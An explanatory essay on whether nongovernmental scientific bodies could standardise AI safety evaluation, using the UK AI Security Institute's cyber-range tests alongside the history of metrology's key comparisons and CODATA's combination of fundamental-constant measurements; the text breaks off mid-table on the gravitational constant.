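# Can nongovernmental scientific bodies set shared standards for AI safety evaluation?

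## What is a standard for AI safety evaluation, and what kinds of body set standards?

An AI safety evaluation is a test meant to show whether an AI system can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards hold. AI companies run these tests on their own models. Government institutes also run them, as do third-party evaluators, which are organisations that neither built nor sell the system they test. Two evaluators who test the same model for the same danger may use different tasks, tools and definitions of success, and then their scores are not directly comparable.

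Older sciences faced similar problems. Since the late nineteenth century, physicists, chemists and measurement laboratories have agreed on the values of constants, the names of substances, units and test methods, often through bodies that could not order anyone to comply. Whether such bodies could do the same for AI depends partly on what counts as a standard and partly on how independent of governments the older bodies were.

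### One test and the choices behind its score

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK government, uses two main kinds of test to assess whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must chain many steps together across several machines in a simulated network. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Its designers estimate that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

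In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model was the first to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, and succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Each figure fairly describes the model's skill at cyberattacks, so a headline writer could choose either 30% or 73%.

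The evaluators also made several choices before they had any results. The biggest is probably the computing budget, which they count in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Each attempt at the range could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the ranges, compared seven models at different budgets and found that performance rose log-linearly with no plateau, so each tenfold increase in budget added roughly the same amount of progress. How far a model gets therefore depends on the budget evaluators choose. In a later study that also covered software engineering, mathematics and healthcare, AISI found that fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what models can do, especially newer ones.

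Yet the same institute sometimes sets a low token budget on purpose. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses a model's results across a set of tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a horizon of 16 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the evaluators cannot calculate a horizon. The cap understates what models can do, but AISI accepts this so that it can compare models over time.

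Someone who wanted to know the worst a model could do would instead raise the budget, rework the prompts and build a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work. Evaluators call this effort elicitation. The two set-ups suit different questions and neither is wrong, but a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which question the evaluator asked.

Two more choices are easy to miss. One is the exact version of the model. In AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved state of the same model, under the same name) finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, a range built around industrial equipment, which no model had completed before. The other choice is whether the developer's safeguards are on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that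 two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while a third, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show how far a member of the public would get with the product on sale, only what the models are able to do.

### Uncertainty, traceability and construct validity

Metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for what can go wrong here, and three of them matter throughout.

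Measurement uncertainty is a range within which the measurer believes the true value lies, stated with a level of confidence. Consider the 3 successes in 10. If the attempts are independent of one another, the usual exact calculation gives a 95% interval running from about 7% to about 65%. For 6 in 10 it runs from about 26% to about 88%. The two ranges overlap so much that these twenty attempts cannot, on their own, establish that the newer checkpoint is better at The Last Ones. (Its success on Cooling Tower is a further reason to think so.)

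Those intervals cover only random variation between runs. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty too, and AISI's longest time horizons rest on just six tasks of eight hours or more. To account for this, AISI resamples both tasks and runs at random a thousand times and publishes the spread of the results. AISI also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for the model's success at turning a known vulnerability into a working attack. However, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain in a CAISI post, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars altogether.

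Traceability is an unbroken chain of calibrations that links a result to an agreed reference. Two shop scales agree because each was checked against known weights, which were themselves checked against better ones, and so on back to a standard in a national laboratory. Duncan's *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI* describes this as the speciality of national metrology institutes, the laboratories that keep a country's measurement standards, such as NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The cyberattack test has no such chain. Its closest equivalent to a unit is an hour of expert work, and AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI acknowledges that other experts might have been faster or slower. There is no reference expert to check them against.

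Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. Keller and colleagues give the example of a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests on a model's accuracy at answering maths problems. A test can have very little uncertainty and still lack construct validity. The Last Ones had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks and would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Failures can also mislead. In April the model did not finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so its skill with industrial systems went largely untested. Zero Energy is somewhat closer to a real network because it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

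### Five things people call a standard

The word "standard" covers at least five different things. For the cyberattack test they would look like this:

1. A definition or vocabulary. Two laboratories would mean the same thing by "solved the range", "attempt" or "expert-level". The rules by which chemists name compounds are a standard of this sort.
2. A test method. Evaluators would agree on the token budget, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success.
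3. A reference value or reference dataset, which everyone compares their own results with. In physics it might be the recommended value of the gravitational constant. Here it might be a common set of tasks with carefully timed human results. Duncan suggests that quality-assured benchmark datasets would be a useful service to companies that want to test their AI.
4. A reporting format. Anyone who published a score would also state the budget, the checkpoint, the state of the safeguards and the uncertainty. Keller and colleagues find that reports of model performance often lack the details a reader needs to judge whether the measurement is valid.
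5. A limit, which says how much risk is acceptable. An example would be a rule that no company may release a model that completes The Last Ones in more than one attempt in ten.

Vocabularies, methods, references and formats are largely scientific matters. People sometimes argue about them for years, but they can test their positions with experiments and consistency checks. A limit also depends on how people weigh benefits against risks. Two laboratories could agree that a model completes the attack three times in ten and still disagree about releasing it, because one gives more weight to the network defenders who would use the model and the other to the hospitals that might be attacked. More measurement would clarify the benefits and risks but wouldn't settle how to weigh them.

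Some international bodies are designed to evaluate scientific evidence without setting standards. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, the United Nations committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955. The committee evaluates the sources and effects of radiation, and regulators such as the International Atomic Energy Agency draw on its findings when they write standards. According to the brief, this separation has preserved the committee's neutrality and scientific authority for nearly seventy years. The drawback is that the committee depends on other bodies to act on its findings.

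Even the scientific kinds of standard depend partly on judgements about harm, because those judgements affect test methods. An 80% success threshold suits an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do reliably. An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed may need only one success in ten, so an evaluator worried about that attacker would choose a lower threshold. A committee of scientists can publish both figures and explain the difference, but it cannot work out from the data which figure should trigger a ban.

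### The legal status of the bodies

Most of these standards are voluntary, so nobody is legally required to use one unless a law or contract adopts it. The organisations that write them differ considerably in how close they are to governments. In the strict sense, a nongovernmental scientific body is an organisation of scientists or scientific societies that was not created by a treaty and cannot bind states or companies.

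CODATA, the Committee on Data, fits that description. It is best known for its recommended values of the physical constants. Its constitution describes it as a not-for-profit committee of the International Science Council, whose predecessor founded it in 1966 (CODATA, 2021). The council is a non-governmental association under French law, according to its *Statutes and Rules of Procedure* (2025). Scientific unions hold 40% of its vote on most matters, national academies and research councils another 40%, and other organisations of scientists the remaining 20%.

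A nongovernmental scientific body can still have government members and funding. Government agencies and companies can join CODATA as institutional members with one vote each, although only national members (academies, research councils and the like) and the scientific unions may vote on its constitution. Its parent, the International Science Council, gets most of its money from the dues of its more than 250 members, but the council's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also lists support from the US National Science Foundation and a New Zealand ministry.

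The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) is just as clearly nongovernmental. IUPAC's *Statutes and Bylaws* (2024) define it as a voluntary association under Swiss law. Each member is an organisation, typically a chemical society or an academy, that represents the chemists of one country. IUPAC's objectives include studying topics that "need standardization or codification". A member may leave once it has paid what it owes, and the statutes give unpaid dues as the ground for removing a member.

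The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is also formally independent and non-governmental, but its members are national standards bodies, one from each of 173 countries. According to its membership manual, from about 2014, many of these bodies are part of their country's government or hold a mandate from it, while others are private. The manual also quotes a code in a World Trade Organization agreement that requires national standards bodies to base their own standards on international ones where these exist, unless the international standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. Trade rules can therefore support an ISO standard even when companies use it voluntarily.

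The closest thing AI has to an international measurement body is a network of government institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. So far the Network has produced guidance, including a first best-practice document that AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents as support for third-party evaluators.

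The metrology system, which people often hold up as the model for AI, rests on a treaty. Seventeen states signed the Metre Convention on 20 May 1875 to create the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, *The Metre Convention*). Only states can be full members, and they fund the Bureau. According to a compendium by its legal adviser (BIPM 2018), they must also carry out in good faith the binding decisions of its General Conference, where their governments' delegates sit. In return, their laboratories get calibration and a place in international comparisons. A state that stops paying loses its privileges after three years and may later be excluded.

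The metrology system is therefore only partly an example of setting standards without the state. Scientists have considerable freedom within it. The BIPM committee that directs the technical work has 18 independent members, and the directors of the national laboratories sign the arrangement by which countries recognise each other's measurements, which is not itself a treaty. But in most member states, as BIPM notes, the national laboratory is the official authority for the country's measurement standards, so the directors usually sign with government backing.

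## How did national laboratories come to accept each other's measurements?

National laboratories had no worldwide agreement to accept each other's certificates until 1999, when their directors first signed the arrangement. The Metre Convention had by then given them common references for more than a century.

### Governments, experts and a laboratory

The Convention divides the work among three bodies. Government delegates meet at least once every six years in the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), where each state has one vote. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), made up of 18 experts, directs the technical work. The Bureau (BIPM) is the permanent staff and laboratory at Sèvres, outside Paris. Under Article 3 of the Convention, quoted in BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026), only the Committee may direct the Bureau, and the Committee is under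 the Conference's authority.

In practice, governments control the money and give final approval, while specialists decide what to measure and how. The Conference's resolutions at Versailles in October 2026 covered both the Bureau's funding for 2028 to 2031 and a reference time scale for the Moon. The two groups overlap somewhat, because members of the International Committee have a seat at the Conference by right and may also attend as delegates of their own governments.

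The Bureau's original job was to compare each country's standards with a single set of objects. In 1889 the Conference approved international prototypes of the metre and the kilogram, and 18 states received official copies (Kuanbayev, 2026, *CIPM MRA*). A national kilogram was correct if it matched the prototype at Sèvres, and a country checked this by taking its kilogram there.

That works for a few units, but much less well for the thousands of things that laboratories now measure, such as the voltage of a reference cell or the lead in a sample of drinking water. So from 1927 the International Committee set up consultative committees of specialists from the national laboratories. There are now ten, for fields such as electricity, temperature and chemistry.

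### Why exporters needed an agreement

By the 1990s, pressure for a more formal arrangement came mainly from trade. An exporter whose instruments had been calibrated at home might still have to repeat product tests abroad, because the foreign regulator had no grounds for trusting the home country's certificate. NIST's *Global Accord To Strengthen Measurement Links Across Borders*, issued on the day of the signing, attributed duplicate tests, delays and higher costs to gaps in traceability. Companies that wanted to register under ISO 9000, a family of quality standards, also had to show that their measurements traced back to a national laboratory.

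NIST cited an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that standards and regulations affected 80% of world trade in finished products in some way. The estimate does not measure how much trade was held up by doubts over calibration, which must have been far less. NIST was also promoting a system it had helped to build, but the governments gave much the same reason. In a resolution at the same meeting, the CGPM (1999) cited a rapidly growing need to show that trade-related measurements were equivalent, and the increasing number of recognition agreements under negotiation. If 38 countries had recognised each other in pairs, they would have needed 703 agreements.

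### An agreement with no legal force

On 14 October 1999, laboratory directors from 38 states and representatives of two international organisations signed a mutual recognition arrangement, the CIPM MRA, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). The president of the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt signed for Germany, and the director of the National Institute of Metrology signed for China. The people listed in BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants* are almost all directors, presidents or heads of metrology departments, and hardly any are politicians.

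National laboratories signed CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), which has two parts. In the first, they recognise how closely their national standards agree, as measured by a programme of comparisons. In the second, they recognise the certificates that other participants issue, but only for the quantities and ranges listed in a public database. A laboratory's director may sign only the first part.

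Under paragraph 10.1, the document creates no binding rights, liabilities or obligations in national or international law. Signing commits the laboratory but not necessarily its country's regulators, and a laboratory may leave on six months' notice. Each laboratory remains wholly responsible for its own measurements, so the Bureau doesn't guarantee them.

The arrangement is therefore voluntary, but governments backed it from the start. The International Committee drew it up under authority from the Convention, and the CGPM invited states both to authorise their laboratory directors to sign and to encourage their other agencies to accept the results. The arrangement is good evidence that laboratories can cooperate without a legal duty to accept each other's work, but much weaker evidence that they could have done so without government support.

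A country's main laboratory can share its role with "designated institutes", some of which are private companies. The BIPM list includes the Austrian manufacturer E+E Elektronik, for humidity and air speed, and TransCanada Calibrations, for natural gas flow.

It also matters that the directors already knew one another. According to the CIPM text, the purpose was to extend and consolidate existing confidence. The first provisional results came from comparisons the laboratories had carried out since about 1988, and the new system gave them a common procedure and a public record.

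### How a key comparison works

The most important comparisons are called key comparisons, and BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the current rules for them. A consultative committee first chooses the quantity to be measured. It cannot test everything, so it picks measurements that use the main techniques in a field. A laboratory that does well on these also has evidence that it can provide related services well. One laboratory, the pilot institute, writes the protocol, organises the transport and drafts the report.

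All the participants then measure the same thing. Often this is a transfer standard, a single object such as a weight or an electrical instrument that travels from one laboratory to the next. Sometimes the pilot sends each laboratory its own sample instead. If one object has to travel to every participant, usually no more than three laboratories from each region take part, and the circuit should take no longer than eighteen months.

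Much of the protocol covers how to move the object between laboratories. Someone may have to carry it by hand. If it goes by freight, the sender attaches a warning that only qualified laboratory staff may open the package, so that the shipping department doesn't open it. Customs papers must be presented at each border, and each laboratory checks for damage on arrival. These steps are tedious, but without them nobody could tell whether an error came from the measurement or from damage in transit.

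The protocol covers how to handle the object, which quantity to measure and how to report the result. It doesn't necessarily cover how each laboratory realises the unit, meaning the equipment and procedure with which it produces its own volt or kilogram. This is deliberate, because the comparison is meant to test whether different set-ups give the same answer. Laboratories that used identical equipment might share an error and agree on the wrong value. A key comparison can therefore check laboratories' methods without requiring them to use the same one.

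Each laboratory reports its result to the pilot within six weeks of finishing its measurements, and the other participants don't see it yet. The report must include an uncertainty and a full budget showing where that uncertainty comes from, or the result is left out of the draft.

Under the next rule, if a result looks anomalous, the pilot asks the laboratory to check its arithmetic but does not reveal how large the anomaly is or whether the result is too high or too low. The laboratory then has to check everything, because it can't do what it might if it knew its result was 0.05 too high, which is look for reasons to subtract 0.05. If it finds no numerical mistake, the result stands.

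The pilot then calculates a reference value, normally from the participants' own measurements, using a method set out in the protocol. The participants and the consultative committee must both approve it. CIPM describes this value as a close approximation to the true one, but accepts that an individual laboratory may have come closer. In exceptional cases the committee decides that no reference value is appropriate and compares the laboratories in pairs.

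The first draft of the report, Draft A, identifies every result by laboratory and goes only to the participants. A laboratory with an embarrassing result would most like to withdraw it at this stage, but the BIPM rules allow that only if the cause lies outside the laboratory, for example if the travelling object drifted or broke. Draft B goes to the consultative committee, and once the committee approves it, the final report becomes public with the bad results included.

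### Calculating whether two results agree

The report gives each laboratory a "degree of equivalence", which consists of the difference between the laboratory's value and the reference value, together with the uncertainty of that difference at a 95% level of confidence.

Suppose the reference value is 100.000 with a standard uncertainty of 0.010 (a standard uncertainty is roughly one standard deviation), and that it comes from measurements independent of the two laboratories under test. For a laboratory that reports a value x with standard uncertainty u(x), the calculation is:

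difference d = x − x_ref

expanded uncertainty U(d) = 2 × √(u(x)² + u(x_ref)²)

Multiplying by 2 turns a standard uncertainty into a range with about 95% confidence. If the difference is no larger than U(d), the laboratory's result agrees with the reference.

The reference value is 100.000, with a standard uncertainty of 0.010. Laboratory A reports 100.015 with a standard uncertainty of 0.010. Its difference from the reference value is 0.015, which is less than the expanded uncertainty of that difference, 2 × √(0.010² + 0.010²), or 0.028, so A agrees. Laboratory B reports 100.050 with a standard uncertainty of 0.015. Its difference is 0.050, which is more than the expanded uncertainty of 2 × √(0.015² + 0.010²), or 0.036, so B does not agree.

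B's value may be too high or its uncertainty too small. If B had reported the same 100.050 with a standard uncertainty of 0.023, the expanded uncertainty would have been just over 0.050 and B would have passed. The test therefore measures how realistically a laboratory states its uncertainty as much as how accurate its value is, so a famous laboratory can fail a test that a modest one with crude equipment passes.

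Competition for customers discourages laboratories from publishing huge uncertainties, which this arrangement might otherwise seem to reward. Kuanbayev notes that customers can choose a calibration service on cost, delivery time and uncertainty, at home or abroad, so a laboratory that exaggerates its uncertainty looks worse than its competitors.

Two laboratories can agree with each other even if only one of them, like A here, agrees with the reference. A and B differ by 0.035, just within the expanded uncertainty of that difference, which is 2 × √(0.010² + 0.015²), or 0.036. This is one reason the database also covers degrees of equivalence between pairs of laboratories.

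A 95% range will miss about one time in twenty even when nothing is wrong. The BIPM guidelines for measurements of light allow for this when a laboratory reports many points: up to a twentieth of them may fall outside the range, provided that the misses show no obvious pattern. The reference value also usually isn't independent of the result being tested. If it is a weighted average that includes the laboratory's own result, that result pulls the average closer to itself. When that average gives more weight to more certain results, as is usual, the formula subtracts u(x_ref)² instead of adding it, which makes the test stricter.

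Only a small group of laboratories takes part in the worldwide comparison, so others join through regional ones. Ideally, at least two laboratories should take part in both. If Laboratory A is known to read 0.015 above the world reference and also measures the regional object, the organisers can use its results to place the other regional laboratories on the same scale. The regional comparison doesn't change the world reference value, and the degrees of equivalence it produces have the same status as those from the worldwide comparison.

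### From a comparison to a published capability

Customers use the database; few would read a comparison report. Each entry, called a "calibration and measurement capability", gives a quantity, a range and the uncertainty that the laboratory can normally offer paying clients. An entry might state that a laboratory calibrates thermometers between 0 and 100 °C with an uncertainty of 0.01 °C.

To post such a claim, a laboratory needs a quality system, which an outside accreditation body or its peers may assess, sometimes with a visit. Specialists in its region review the claim first, and then the other regions can review it through a joint committee. The claimed uncertainty must be consistent with the laboratory's comparison results. The joint committee's review took an average of 93 days for one capability, according to *KCDB Report to the JCRB* (Picard and Maniguet, 2021), a progress report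 from the office that runs the database.

If Laboratory B had already published a capability with too small an uncertainty, the pilot would write to B about the bad result and send copies to B's regional organisation and the relevant committees. Within ninety days, the regional organisation must present a plan to correct the problem. If the plan has not worked within six months of the discovery, the organisation must ask for the entry to be "greyed out", which suspends it until B shows that the problem is solved. Under the CIPM text, B can also withdraw the service or publish a larger uncertainty. If B thinks the result was unrepresentative, it may request a new comparison with the pilot or another participant, but the old result remains on the record.

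Rich countries' laboratories also have capabilities suspended. *KCDB Report to the 39th JCRB Meeting* (Picard and Maniguet, 2018) lists those greyed out in the six months to March 2018, including three Japanese and two Chinese capabilities in length, one Italian capability in pressure, and 23 Mexican ones in electricity and thermometry. The total was 265, or about 1% of published capabilities. Picard and Maniguet found that it had reached 513, or about 2%, by March 2021. The 2018 list gives no reasons, so some suspensions may be unrelated to failed comparisons. Still, the laboratories that run the system do lose entries under it. They are not fined, and the penalty is that customers can see the missing entries.

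### The cost in work and time

In early November 2026 the database had 263 participants, 1,288 key comparisons and 26,446 published capabilities, according to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*. It also had 783 supplementary comparisons, which meet needs that the key comparisons don't cover. The participating laboratories come from more than 100 countries, which have about 98% of the world's economic output and, according to BIPM (2026), 85% of its population.

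*A Survey of Key Comparisons*, which Hornikova and Guthrie published through NIST, describes the exercises as time-consuming but necessary for trade. Each participant pays for its own measurements, and the pilot laboratory normally pays for the organisation and the travelling object. After fifteen years, several directors asked for a review, which led to CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016).

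The working group's members came from the laboratories and bodies that run the arrangement, so their verdict that it was a great success "by any measure" carries limited weight. Their complaints are more informative. Comparisons, reviews and the database were taking up significant resources, and the group wanted the total effort to stop rising and to fall where possible. It asked how to constrain the "proliferation" of capabilities. Some laboratories had apparently begun to treat the number of entries as a score, because the group advised them that the number alone was no measure of success. It recommended broader entries that each cover several services, fewer participants in touring comparisons, and lighter review where a mistake would do little harm.

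Some of this seems to have worked. In 2016 there were almost 1,400 comparisons of both kinds and over 24,000 capabilities. Ten years later the number of comparisons had risen by nearly half, but the number of capabilities had risen by only about a tenth. In chemistry and biology, the number of capabilities fell by 3% in the year to March 2021, which Picard and Maniguet attribute to the gradual switch to broader entries.

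The delays have been harder to fix. In 2023 the joint committee complained about reviewers who agreed to check a capability and then did not finish, according to minutes quoted by BIPM. A 2026 BIPM meeting agenda for temperature specialists still listed "difficulties and delays" in the review process. That year's review in chemistry and biology received 311 new or revised claims, and BIPM reported that some claims from earlier rounds were still waiting.

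The comparisons are even slower. The rules allow up to eighteen months for the tour and aim to have results ready for the consultative committee's next meeting, normally three years later. On 30 October 2026 the BIPM database office announced the results of an Asia-Pacific comparison of air-speed measurements among seven economies. That comparison is labelled 2020, and the worldwide comparison it links to is labelled 2011. Two European length comparisons labelled 2009 came out only in the months before March 2018. The labels give only a rough starting date, but long delays are common enough that since 2015 the joint committee has kept a list of comparisons unfinished after five years. By 2021 the list was about half its original length, and in 2024 the committee was again asking the organisers to review the unfinished comparisons.

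Comparisons can be much quicker when the Bureau runs them permanently, as it does in some fields, and laboratories take part one at a time. The first results for technetium-99, a radioactive substance, appeared in October 2026 and included measurements with Canada's laboratory from the same year. Laboratories don't have to wait for a parcel to travel around the world, but the Bureau must always have a suitable reference available.

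A wait of several years is tolerable for mass or voltage because the quantity will still be there to measure. That would be far too long for AI models, which developers replace within months.

### What made it work

The laboratories had something physical to compare. At first it was a metal prototype, and now it is usually an object or sample whose value they can relate to the International System of Units. CIPM acknowledges that some chemical measurements are difficult to relate to these units. In those cases, the laboratories can still compare their results with the reference value that their joint exercise produces. In every case, they need to be confident that they all measured the same thing.

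These comparisons depend on repeatable measurement. A good transfer standard has the same value in the tenth laboratory as in the first, and the pilot laboratory may run a preliminary study to check that it does. If the standard drifts, participants may change or remove results, or abandon the comparison, but only if they all agree. Measuring the standard doesn't normally use it up or alter it. Evaluators who passed an AI model around in the same way would first need to establish that it stayed the same from one test to the next.

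Public money paid for most of the work. In another 1999 resolution, reproduced by BIPM, the General Conference noted that member states were devoting "considerable financial resources" to the Bureau and to their own measurement systems. It also recognised that many smaller states would struggle to afford full membership, so it opened the arrangement to them as Associates. By January 2026 there were 64 member states and 36 Associates. Most national laboratories already had staff, equipment and a public duty to maintain standards, so the arrangement could require extra work from them without anyone first having to find funding for the laboratories.

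Finally, people needed the certificates. Kuanbayev presents the arrangement as a way to show traceability under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, and cites guidance from Europe's aviation safety regulator as one example of its use. Kuanbayev works for the Bureau and was making the case for it, but the demand predates the arrangement, since exporters were already paying for duplicate tests in 1999. Any laboratory can leave on six months' notice, but its customers would then have a harder time getting their certificates accepted abroad, even though its instruments would be just as accurate.

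## How does CODATA settle on one value when experiments disagree?

A key comparison shows how far each laboratory is from a shared reference value, but anyone calculating with the mass of the electron or the strength of gravity needs a single number, preferably the one everyone else uses. CODATA publishes such numbers, each with an uncertainty. Its Task Group on Fundamental Constants combines the world's experiments by least squares, a method that gives more weight to more precise results. When the results differ by more than their uncertainties can explain, the group usually keeps them all and increases the uncertainties.

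### A list that nobody has to use

Physicists combined experiments in this way long before CODATA existed. Physics Today credits Raymond Birge of Berkeley, who reviewed the constants in 1929, with first using least squares to estimate the electron's charge and mass together with Planck's constant. In 1969, researchers at RCA Laboratories and the University of Pennsylvania published a full set of recommended values. Other physicists received the set well, but as Mohr, Newell and colleagues note in *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), it had no formal link to a recognised international body. CODATA set up its task group the same year. The group issued lists dated 1973, 1986 and 1998, and has produced one every four years since. NIST attributes the four-year schedule partly to the computerisation of the 1998 work.

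CODATA is nongovernmental, but governments employ most of the people who do this work. The report on the latest list, dated 2022, names 16 members, two of them emeritus. Eleven are from BIPM or national measurement laboratories, including four from NIST, and the rest are from universities and research institutes. The members come from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The report's four authors are all at NIST.

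Under CODATA's *Task Group Guidelines 2025*, CODATA's president appoints or confirms a task group's co-chairs in consultation with the executive committee. The co-chairs propose the members, and the General Assembly votes on whether the group should continue.

No rule obliges a textbook author or a laboratory to use CODATA's values. Their main attraction is consistency, which matters because equations link the constants to one another. The Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, equals α²mc/2h, where α is the fine-structure constant (a measure of the strength of electromagnetism), m is the electron's mass, c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. If an author took each of these from a different experiment, the two sides of the equation wouldn't match. CODATA's values satisfy all such equations at once. For many purposes, using the same value as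 everyone else also matters more than having the last digit right.

The list gained official force in 2019, when a revision of the International System of Units replaced the metal kilogram with a definition based on a fixed value of h. The revision also fixed the elementary charge, the Boltzmann constant and the Avogadro constant. The new units had to match the old ones as closely as possible, so metrologists needed the best available values. CODATA's task group is not part of BIPM, but the consultative committee for units chose it to prepare the numbers, according to BIPM. The group made a special adjustment in the summer of 2017, and the units committee and the International Committee approved the results. By then physicists had been using the group's lists for more than forty years.

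### Combining three results

Suppose that three laboratories measure the same quantity and report 10.0, 10.2 and 10.6, with standard uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. A plain average would ignore the fact that the third laboratory is less sure of its result. Least squares instead looks for the value that makes the total misfit as small as possible. To calculate the misfit, one divides each result's distance from the proposed value by that result's uncertainty, squares it, and adds up the squares. For a single quantity, the answer is a weighted mean:

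weight of each result: w = 1/u²

weighted mean = Σ(w × x) / Σw

uncertainty of the mean = 1/√Σw

Here x is a laboratory's result and u is its uncertainty. The weights are 100, 100 and 25, so the weighted mean is (1000 + 1020 + 265)/225, or 10.16. Its uncertainty is 1/√225, or 0.07.

The next step is to check whether the three results are compatible. Each result's normalised residual is its distance from the mean divided by its own uncertainty.

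| Result | Uncertainty | Weight | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 0.1 | 100 | −1.6 |
| 10.2 | 0.1 | 100 | +0.4 |
| 10.6 | 0.2 | 25 | +2.2 |

The sum of the squared residuals is called chi-squared, and here it is 7.6. If the laboratories have stated their uncertainties correctly, chi-squared should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of results minus the number of quantities fitted, in this case 3 − 1 = 2. Chance alone would produce a value of 7.6 or more only about 2% of the time. The Birge ratio expresses the excess as a single factor:

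Birge ratio = √(chi-squared / degrees of freedom) = √(7.6/2) = 1.9

The three results scatter about 1.9 times as much as expected from their stated uncertainties, so those uncertainties are probably too small. The usual remedy is to multiply all three uncertainties by 1.9. This doesn't change the results' relative weights, so the mean is still 10.16, but its uncertainty grows from 0.07 to 0.13.

CODATA uses a slightly different rule, choosing a factor large enough to bring every normalised residual down to 2 or less. The largest residual here is 2.2, so a factor of 1.11 would be enough, and the uncertainty would still round to 0.07. With only three results, this rule can be much more lenient than the Birge ratio. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) reports that medical researchers generally prefer a third approach, the random-effects model. The model adds the same extra variance to every result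 instead of multiplying the uncertainties, which makes the weights more equal. A standard version gives 10.22 ± 0.14, so the recommended value changes here too.

The three numbers alone don't show which method is right. Multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor makes sense if all the laboratories have underestimated their errors in roughly the same proportion. Europhysics News (1987) published a warning that expanding uncertainties uniformly can "hardly be justified" when the data come from unrelated sources with different physical content. A committee should state which method it chose so that others can redo the calculation.

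### The 2022 adjustment

The real calculation covers many constants at once. In the 2022 adjustment, the task group had 133 input data and 79 unknowns. It wrote each measurement as an equation in the unknowns, then found the 79 values that gave the smallest total misfit, measured by chi-squared. With 54 degrees of freedom, chi-squared was 109.6, and the probability of a value at least that large arising by chance is about 0.001%. Eight of the data accounted for about 70% of chi-squared. Six were frequencies of light from hydrogen and its heavier form, deuterium, and the other two came from experiments on the recoil of rubidium and caesium atoms.

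The group then widened the uncertainties of two families of data by different factors. It applied a factor of 1.7 to all the data on hydrogen, deuterium and related atoms, including results that fitted well, so that each would keep its relative influence. It applied a factor of 2.5 to six data points that bear on the fine-structure constant. Chi-squared fell to 44.2, below 54. Using separate factors for different kinds of experiment partly addresses the 1987 objection.

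The group leaves some data out. In 2018 it used values of the proton's radius from experiments that scatter electrons off protons, but it dropped them in 2022 because physicists could not agree on how to analyse the data, and different methods gave significantly different radii. The theoretical value of the muon's magnetism differed from experiment by 4.2 standard uncertainties, and the group omitted it too, partly because the gap might be a sign of unknown physics. When a team repeats its own experiment with much better equipment, the group usually replaces the old result with the new one. These decisions depend on judgement, and the group explains each one in its published report.

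### The gravitational constant

The hardest case is G, the constant that sets the strength of gravity between two masses. Gravity is very weak, and laboratories have to measure it between metal objects small enough to move around, often by how far their pull twists a thin fibre. Physicists know the strength of electromagnetism about 100,000 times more precisely than G, according to Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down*.

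CODATA's recommended value is 6.67430 ± 0.00015, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². It is based on sixteen experiments, all listed by Mohr and colleagues. The ten most precise are below, with each result's distance from the recommended value in multiples of its own stated uncertainty.

| Laboratory and year | G | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington, 2000 | 6.674255 ± 0.000092 | −0.5 |
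| BIPM, 2001 | 6.67559 ± 0.00027 | +4.8 |
| Measurement Standards Laboratory, New Zealand, 2003 | 6.67387 ± 0.00027 | −1.6 |
| University of Zurich, 2006 | 6.67425 ± 0.00012 | −0.4 |
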